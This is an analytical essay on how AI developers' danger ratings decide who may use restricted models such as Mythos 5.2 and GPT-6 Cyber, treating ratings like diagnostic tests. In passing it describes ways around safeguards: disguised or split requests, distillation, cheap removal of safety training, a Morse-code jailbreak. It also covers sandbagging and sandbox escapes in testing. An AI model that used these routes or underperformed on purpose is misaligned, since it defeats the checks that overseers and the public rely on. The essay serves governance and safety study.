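# How far a developer's danger rating can be trusted to decide who may use a restricted AI system

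## How a danger rating decides who may use an AI system

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, mainly through hacking or making biological and chemical weapons. The developer uses the results to give the model a danger rating, which is its judgement of which thresholds the model has crossed on a scale published in advance. In 2026, these ratings began to directly affect which abilities each customer can use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, now limit the riskiest abilities of their strongest models to customers they have vetted, and give everyone else a product with stronger safeguards.

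Restricting access this way protects people only if the rating is right and the restriction holds, and a developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and unauthorised users reportedly gained access to it the same day. That is evidence against Anthropic's access controls, but not against its assessment of the model. The opposite failure attracts less attention. A developer underrates a model and sells it to anyone, while the identity checks on its other products work perfectly.

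### From threat model to access control

Rating a system's danger starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how they would do it, and where they would get stuck without help. A lone amateur who wants a known pathogen would get stuck in different places from a state laboratory that wants a new one, so the two threats require different tests. The developer's staff write the threat models with advice from outside specialists, then use them to write capability thresholds, which describe how capable a system must be before it requires stronger protections.

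The two relevant thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real and critical systems and build working zero-day exploits for them (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) without human intervention. The second is to devise a new attack strategy against well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only the general aim. The April 2025 edition of the framework defines a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

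Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with the kinds of weapons that people already know how to make, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. The 2025 edition had a similar pair of thresholds that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower threshold was significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the upper was a substantial boost to a moderately resourced state programme with expert staff. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

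All of these thresholds describe what someone could do in the world, but tests produce scores, so a person has to judge whether the scores show that a threshold has been reached. One example is GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model that OpenAI launched on 5 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) lists the sort of results OpenAI had to judge: 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, graded as high-severity, and working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that the model had reproduced. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same testing system. Firefox and the Linux kernel are surely hardened, real systems, so the counts are relevant to that part of the definition of Critical. They don't establish how many systems count as "many", or whether the model worked without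 human intervention, since Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes researchers using it to find the flaws.

Outside organisations do some of the testing, but the developer decides the rating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two other outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, examined the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, one level above its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer can also act before it has proof. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its general-purpose model, and later rated it Critical. In August 2026, before giving that rating, the company moved work on Astra into isolated test environments, cut back network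 and tool access, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new rules, so its own staff were the first to have their access reduced.

Then the developer sorts its customers into access tiers, groups of users who get the same abilities on the same terms, and sets up access controls to keep everyone else out. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, relies on identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*). Customers and governments also affect who gets access. A customer who signs the attestation but leaves credentials unsecured weakens these controls, and a government can override the developer's decision about who belongs in a tier. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and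 Anthropic withdrew them from all customers until the government relented.

### One model in two tiers: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's present arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing, through which the company gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April 2026, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. Two months later, Anthropic divided its next model into two versions. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers who would get access through Glasswing.

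Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. The safeguards had changed in that Anthropic had built request filters, programs that screen prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones, and now trusted them enough to release the model to the public behind them. Nobody had found the model to be less dangerous, and Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

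The versions of 9 November 2026 keep the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as a single model. Fable's filters block exploit generation, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) and most biology research tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Organisations that want the fuller abilities apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

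These filters also block harmless work. Anthropic tuned the ones on Fable 5 conservatively and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks isn't evidence of that, because blocks fall whether a filter stops catching harmless requests or harmful ones. Finding out which has happened requires a test with known attacks.

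A third way to use Mythos 5.2 is through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors repositories as the code changes and tracks repairs. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining a verification programme. In its system card for the 5.1 models (the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results), Anthropic distinguished this route from "direct access", which it reserved for vetted individuals and organisations. Claude Security customers receive the model's findings but can't use the model freely, which limits what they can ask for. But a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the risk depends largely on whose code the customer may scan.

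It is unclear which danger rating these restrictions are based on. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, a finding that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in his review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's filters still block most biology research, so they cannot depend on a CB-2 rating. The card covers cybersecurity in its own chapter, separate from the evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's hacking restrictions therefore may not be based on a scale comparable to OpenAI's High and Critical ratings.

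### A model rated Critical: GPT-6 Cyber and Daybreak

In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, which give customers different models for different kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models, with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for cybersecurity, for use in vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Blue as defensive and Red as also covering offensive tasks. Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*.

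Shivam gives figures from an internal OpenAI evaluation that used requests to chain exploits together, bypass authentication and gain higher privileges on a machine, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards on, and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. On requests like these, Blue is barely less restricted than the ordinary product, and a Red customer mainly gains a model trained not to refuse. There was demand for such a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. However, OpenAI chose risky requests for the evaluation, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often Blue refuses everyday security work.

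GPT-6 Cyber ranks higher still. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws an attacker could use, confirm that they are real, and stay within the limits its users set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers have it so far, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI offers the model only to selected Daybreak Red customers and promises to widen access over time. Business Today lists further controls, including continuous monitoring for misaligned behaviour and IP allowlisting, which restricts high-risk tools to network addresses registered beforehand.

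In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and confining frontier cyber capabilities to a small number of selected organisations. The launch of GPT-6 Cyber is slightly at odds with this policy because it looks much like such confinement, at least at first. OpenAI eases the restriction partly through intermediaries. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes security firms that use OpenAI's most advanced cyber models on behalf of their customers, so that a hospital or a water company could benefit without its own account.

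Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same danger rating, but OpenAI offers Astra through Daybreak Blue and limits GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in Red. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra, used through Blue, refused all of them. Anthropic similarly places one model in two tiers. A danger rating shows that a model needs safeguards, but the model's tier depends on which safeguards the developer has and how far it trusts them.

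| Product | Who may use it | What stands between the user and the riskiest abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Request filters, with another model answering blocked requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations in a verification programme | Vetting and monitoring; looser filters |
| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | The product's limited range of tasks |
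| GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | The model's refusals and adjusted safeguards |
| GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red | Selected Red customers | Vetting, network limits and monitoring |

### Restricting a model, a user or a request

"Restricted" covers several different things in that table, and each can fail in a different way. A developer can restrict a model by keeping its trained parameters (the weights) on its own machines, by not offering the model at all, or by limiting what the model is able to do. If a model lacks an ability, the developer doesn't need to check who is using it, and someone who steals the weights doesn't get that ability. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. This left both models roughly on a par with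 its model Opus 5.5 in those skills.

Restricting users means vetting people and organisations, which fails when the vetting approves the wrong person or someone else gets an approved person's credentials. Restricting requests means filtering them, which fails when someone disguises a dangerous request as an ordinary one or splits it into parts that look harmless. Anthropic tries to catch split requests by monitoring for patterns of misuse across many requests. Distillation can also get around the restrictions, without any single dangerous request. Somebody trains another model on Claude's answers, and that model ends up with similar capabilities and none of the safeguards. Anthropic believes this happens at industrial scale, and has reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

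The ratings High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do, which is different from what it tends to do and from how well its developer has guarded it. The announcements that give these ratings also include many figures on the other two, and the figures can move in opposite directions. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved in scans for vulnerabilities in Firefox, an increase in capability. Anthropic also tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for testing) on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1, so by this measure of tendency the more capable model behaved better.

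OpenAI reports a similar figure for GPT-6 Cyber, which avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests, even without special instructions. This restraint protects bystanders when an honest tester runs the model. It protects them much less when the user is the attacker, because the attacker sets the scope. The clearest example of safeguards is Astra's refusal of every task on RemoteExploitBench, which gave it a score of zero. A careless reader could take that score for inability, but Astra's own developer rates the model Critical.

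### Structured access, and who should assign the tiers

Glasswing and Daybreak apply an older idea, which the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access in 2022. A developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface that it controls, so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because anyone can download the model's parameters, and the developer can't monitor a downloaded copy, update its safeguards or withdraw it. The danger rating also becomes less reliable, because it applies to the version that the developer tested and users can modify their copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model for under $200 of computing, and conclude that testing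 the original model reveals little about modified versions.

Under structured access, the developer decides who may use a system. Toh and Jain, who write for the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, want to change that and propose three tiers of access. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, anonymously if need be, and their abilities would be deliberately kept modest. Systems for exploration, meaning research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with a full record of use. An assessor would consider a system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use together with its safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. Developers now make this assessment themselves, which is fast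 but has no independent check. Legislators could set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, that use common published criteria.

Toh and Jain propose a design that no one has tried. Their highest-tier rule is cautious, since one alarming reading is enough to restrict a system, even if the reading is wrong. The proposal would also end Anthropic's current arrangement. Toh and Jain say that a system's purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability, and that good safeguards can ease the conditions within a tier but cannot move a system out of it. Read strictly, that puts Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2, among the systems for vetted organisations only. Moving the decision to a public body would remove the developer's interest in a convenient answer. It would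 improve the rating's accuracy less, because the new assessors would work from the developer's own evidence of safety and could, as Toh and Jain suggest, reuse developers' existing thresholds and tests.

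## How a rating can be wrong, and what follows from each error

Anyone who rates a model's danger, whether a developer or a public body, can make two kinds of mistake. They can miss a danger by rating a model below a threshold that it reaches, or raise a false alarm by rating it at or above a threshold that it does not reach. A missed danger can put a model capable of causing severe harm on general sale, while a false alarm keeps a useful tool from people who would have done no harm with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) expect outside evaluators to make fewer errors of both kinds if developers give them more access and more time.

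### The rating as a diagnostic test

Doctors face the same two errors when they screen patients. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, explains how researchers judge a screening test by comparing its results with those of a reference standard, a more authoritative test whose results they accept. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screening test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition. For a danger rating, the condition is reaching the threshold, and the test is the whole process that ends in the developer's judgement.

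The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose developers rate 100 models, of which 20 truly reach the threshold. With a sensitivity of 80%, they catch 16 of the 20 and miss 4. With a specificity of 90%, they clear 72 of the other 80 and wrongly flag 8. They therefore rate 24 models dangerous, 8 of them wrongly, and 76 models safe, 4 of them wrongly, so a model rated safe has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous.

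That last figure is the one that matters for a decision to release, and it is easy to confuse with the 20% of dangerous models that the process misses. Trevethan warns against this confusion because sensitivity describes how a test performs on known cases and is little help by itself in interpreting a particular result. He cites a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%, which finds nearly everyone who has the condition because it flags nearly everyone. A developer could likewise miss no dangerous model by rating every model dangerous, but the rating would not help decide who should have access.

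Sensitivity depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. If weak elicitation cuts sensitivity to 50%, developers miss 10 of the 20 dangerous models, and those 10 make up 12.2% of the 82 models they rate safe. Worse testing also makes the models look safer, because developers rate only 18 of them dangerous instead of 24.

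How far a safe rating can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that the more common a disease is, the less a negative result can be trusted. The same applies to AI, because more models reach any fixed danger threshold as the technology improves. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, 18.2% of those rated safe would be dangerous, even with the original sensitivity and specificity. Testing that was good enough for one generation of models can therefore become inadequate for the next.

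| Illustrative case, 100 models | Rated dangerous | Of these, false alarms | Rated safe | Of these, missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 24 | 8 | 76 | 4 (5.3%) |
| Weak elicitation: sensitivity 50% | 18 | 8 | 82 | 10 (12.2%) |
| Higher base rate: 50 dangerous | 45 | 5 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |

When a danger is rare, most alarms about it can be false even if the test is fairly good. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. Likewise, if very few models could help to make a novel biological weapon, most alarms about that ability might be false.

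Unlike a medical test, a danger rating can't be checked against a reference standard, because the only conclusive test would be to let people attempt severe harm. Nobody can say which 20 models reach the threshold, so developers can't calculate the sensitivity of their ratings. False alarms are also harder to discover than missed dangers, because few people can use a restricted model and find out how little it can do. A false alarm can therefore go unnoticed for years, whereas an attack carried out with a publicly available model would expose a missed danger.

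Running several tests helps less when they share the same weaknesses. If a developer treats an alarm from either of two tests as sufficient, and each test misses 20% of dangerous models independently of the other, together they miss only 4%. But *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, points out that the error rates of two checks can't be multiplied this way if the checks fail for the same reasons. Two hacking tests that use the same poor prompts, for example, will miss largely the same models. A second test also adds false alarms, which in the example could nearly double from 8 to about 15.

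### What a failed test rules out

A model that builds a working exploit during a test clearly can build one, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt or too little time. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the worst behaviour that testers find, and concludes that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release.

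OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A critic, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. For decisions about access, the critic is right. A developer that wants to sell a model to everyone has to claim an upper limit on the model's abilities, but tests establish only a lower one, so the developer relies on assumptions about how good its elicitation was. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a testing configuration.

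Even the lower bound applies only to the tested task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents can do very well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. A high score on a simplified hacking exercise can therefore cause a false alarm. The paper also describes how capable agents can fail for incidental reasons.

Chance also affects the result. Suppose a developer gives a model the same task n times and the model fails every time. If the model's true chance of success is p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of so many failures. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this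 limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

If a model fails all 10 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%, so it could still be a model that succeeds one time in four. After 100 straight failures the limit drops to about 3%, and a developer needs 299 to get it below 1%. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of runs, and also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. More runs can't answer that question, because if the prompt was poor, 299 failures show only how the model performs with that prompt.

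### Rare successes and repeated attempts

A small chance of success matters because an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer who runs the same model only ten times in a short test has an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

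The calculation requires every attempt to have the same 2% chance, whatever happened on the earlier ones. This assumption fails when 2% is an average over targets of unequal difficulty. For example, the model might break into one of ten targets on 20% of attempts and never break into the other nine. An attacker who picks one of the ten at random and makes 100 attempts on it then has only about a 10% chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that when success rates differ between tasks, the calculation gives only an upper bound. As attempts increase, the share of tasks solved levels off at the share the model can ever solve.

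Testers generally can't find that ceiling from a limited number of runs. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two imaginary systems that succeed on 10% of attempts on average, with the same correlation between attempts. Given unlimited attempts, one would eventually solve every task and the other only about 53%. A developer can't assume that a task with no successes is impossible for the model just because other tasks are impossible for it.

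Unequal difficulty protects a well-defended target much better than it protects the public. An attacker who doesn't mind which of the ten systems he breaks into can make ten attempts on each, including the weak one, which brings his chance of success back up to 89%. Criminals who want money from any victim can work this way, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files cannot.

Attempts may also go wrong in similar ways. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, compared five attempts at each of 300 software problems. Failed attempts often went to the same places in the code by different steps. The study does not establish why they failed. But Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at one fixed problem. Both findings can be true if an agent keeps going to the wrong place because the problem is too hard for it. In that case, differences in difficulty between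 problems explain most of the departure from the simple formula.

Bay and Yearick stress that someone also has to recognise the one attempt that worked. An attacker with a copy of the target software can run each exploit and see whether it succeeds, so 99 failures matter little. But a novice with 100 versions of a laboratory procedure can't pick out the correct one without doing the laboratory work. A low success rate is therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology, except where the attacker must try each exploit on a live system and the defenders may notice.

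### The argument from inability

A developer that releases a model widely because it could not do the dangerous tasks in its tests is making an inability argument. This is one type of safety case, the kind of argument that companies in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation use to show that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the different types with a robber who won't steal a diamond. The reason may be that he is an infant, which is an inability argument, or that he is in jail, which is a control argument.

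In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out an inability argument for hacking. One threat they consider is a model that helps a technical non-expert find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. To test for this threat, they use proxy tasks, which are exercises that are safe to run and should predict real ability, and compare the model's results with what people at each skill level can do. They also list "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail. Together with *Safety Cases*, their template shows that "it failed our tests, so it is safe to release" depends on five premises.

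1. The testers have thought of the methods that real attackers would use. They will miss some, and governments keep some known methods secret. Goemans and colleagues reply that developers should consult national security agencies and test the least demanding routes to harm, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. For novel attacks, which no one can list in advance, they rely on monitoring after release. They concede that the harm could come faster than the response, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

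2. A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the real thing. An evaluator under pressure to approve a release may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and separate scores may hide what the model can do when it combines its skills. Outside specialists can check the choice of tasks, and experiments with people can show what the scores mean. However, volunteers in an experiment may not have an attacker's motivation or face the same practical constraints.

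3. The model fails the tasks even after developers train it to do them. With few runs, it may have failed by chance, and a fault in the test could have the same effect. More runs deal with the first problem, and independent reviewers who read the transcripts may find the second.

4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. It may not, because the model might be able to do the task by a different method from the one in the training examples, or the developer may have too few examples. A state could have better ones, such as a private database of software flaws. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that the assumptions behind this premise are poorly understood, which makes it perhaps the weakest of the five.

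5. The model stays incapable for as long as people use it. Users may build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, or they may train the model further. The developer can watch for such advances and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, provided that nobody else has the weights.

All five premises have to hold. If a developer were 90% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 59% sure of the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for a small part of the hacking argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. To be 95% confident in a conclusion with seven supporting components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, which they doubt anyone could reach where the evidence involves judgements about the future. These figures measure confidence in the argument,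 though, and a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails. Barrett and colleagues also note that different lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence.

### What a safety margin can offer

The usual reply to these objections is a safety margin, so that the conclusion holds even if the premises are somewhat wrong. One way to get a margin is to test the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those, it would have to improve a great deal before it could do the real one. *Safety Cases* calls for a large margin, because it is hard to rule out that later advances, such as better scaffolding, will make a system dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model below it would still lack a dangerous ability even if it performed somewhat better in the world than in the test. The European Union's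 code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for a margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify it before release, taking account of the limitations of their evaluations.

In the diagnostic example, a margin means flagging models at a lower score. This raises sensitivity, say to 95%, and reduces specificity, say to 70%. Only 1 of the 57 models rated safe is then dangerous, or 1.8%. But developers rate 43 models dangerous, and 24 of those ratings are false alarms, so more than half the restrictions are unnecessary.

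Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm from each error. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. One missed danger on that scale could outweigh many false alarms. The harm from a false alarm varies much more. It is small if customers only have to verify their identity, and larger if the developer refuses to release a model that hospitals could have used to find flaws in their own systems.

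A safety margin works only if it is larger than the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in the tests and what people can get it to do later. Researchers have measured such gaps in experiments, but a developer can't know in advance how large the next one will be. A 20-point margin on a test may easily cover a small improvement in prompting but not the gain from a new training method.

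Margins also shrink as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates the inability argument as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems. It argues that a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical for hacking, so it can no longer make the inability argument there and has to rely on restricting access. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 is still a claim of inability, so the five premises apply to it.

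### When the access control fails

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds under which a developer may go ahead if the model's abilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safeguards are in place. The first condition depends on the rating and the second on the restriction, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Access control holds | Access control fails |
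|---|---|---|
| Rating right | Approved users can still misuse a dangerous model, and the restrictions block some harmless work. | Outsiders get an ability that the developer knows is dangerous. The developer can warn likely victims and try to cut off access. |
| Rating wrong | Missed danger: attackers use the model as ordinary customers. False alarm: defenders lose a useful tool. | Missed danger: outsiders get an ability that nobody has prepared for. False alarm: outsiders get a model that is less dangerous than its developer believes. |

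A developer may underrate a model by one level, restricting it as High when it should be Critical. If someone then steals a password that gives access to the model, the developer may treat the theft as less urgent than it is.

Evidence about access control is little help in judging the rating, because the two fail for different reasons. A rating can be wrong because of poor tests or poor judgement, while access control fails through stolen credentials or careless vetting, and leaks become more likely as more people have access. The reported leak of Mythos Preview was therefore not evidence that Anthropic's rating was wrong, nor would a year without a leak have been evidence that it was right.

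The absence of known attacks is hard to interpret. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, distinguishes a model's capability from the harm that actually occurs, which also depends on where the model is deployed, what its users intend and whether a filter screens its answers. If nobody has caused severe harm with a model, the model may be incapable of it, its filters may be working, or no capable attacker may have tried.

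A developer chooses its controls to suit the rating, so a model rated too low will usually have weak controls, and an attacker may not need to break them.

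## Developers' rating documents: who decides, and on what grounds

A developer fits its controls to the rating, so those controls depend on who gives the rating and what they base it on. Developers set out their rules in advance in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and report each model's tests and rating in its system card. These documents are good evidence of how a developer decides but weaker evidence that its decisions are right, because the developer chooses which results to publish and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

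### Who proposes, reviews and approves a rating

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. Staff set an "indicative threshold" for each test beforehand, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has reached one of those levels, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. It also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. The company's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

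OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* largely lets the company decide whether to involve outsiders. OpenAI promises independent capability tests only if it thinks a launch warrants them and they are available and feasible. Its advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes two further provisions, which let the board reverse a decision and the leadership decide without the advisory group.

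It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI disbanded the team a few weeks before it had to judge its first Critical model.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions, made the decision. Staff sent them reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the two then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic asked for comments inside and outside the company, but it had no standing advisory committee like OpenAI's. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and complaints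 about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

### How much is score and how much is judgement

Test scores inform OpenAI's ratings, but the advisory group also applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment", for example about how sound the tests were. Low scores carry more weight than high ones, because the group may clear the model and recommend no further action if no test reaches its indicative threshold, while a high score still needs interpreting. If a threshold is too high, the group can therefore miss a danger without anyone looking further.

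The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much interpretation a rating can involve. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra had reached High, the level at which a model could help novices make known biological threats. Astra refused many questions because OpenAI had trained it to, so its raw scores understate its capability. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success.

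| Test | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, usually learned by hands-on work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed two of the four tests and failed one whether or not refusals were included. It passed the fourth, on tacit knowledge, only when they were included. OpenAI used the higher figures, which gave Astra three passes, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. It also warned that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative. Laboratory studies with people might still change the rating.

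The thresholds also depend on judgement. For Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. Astra fell short on all of them. For example, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 when predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI admitted that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those thresholds were too high, Astra could have missed them even if it deserved a Critical rating in biology.

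### The Astra rating, August to September 2026

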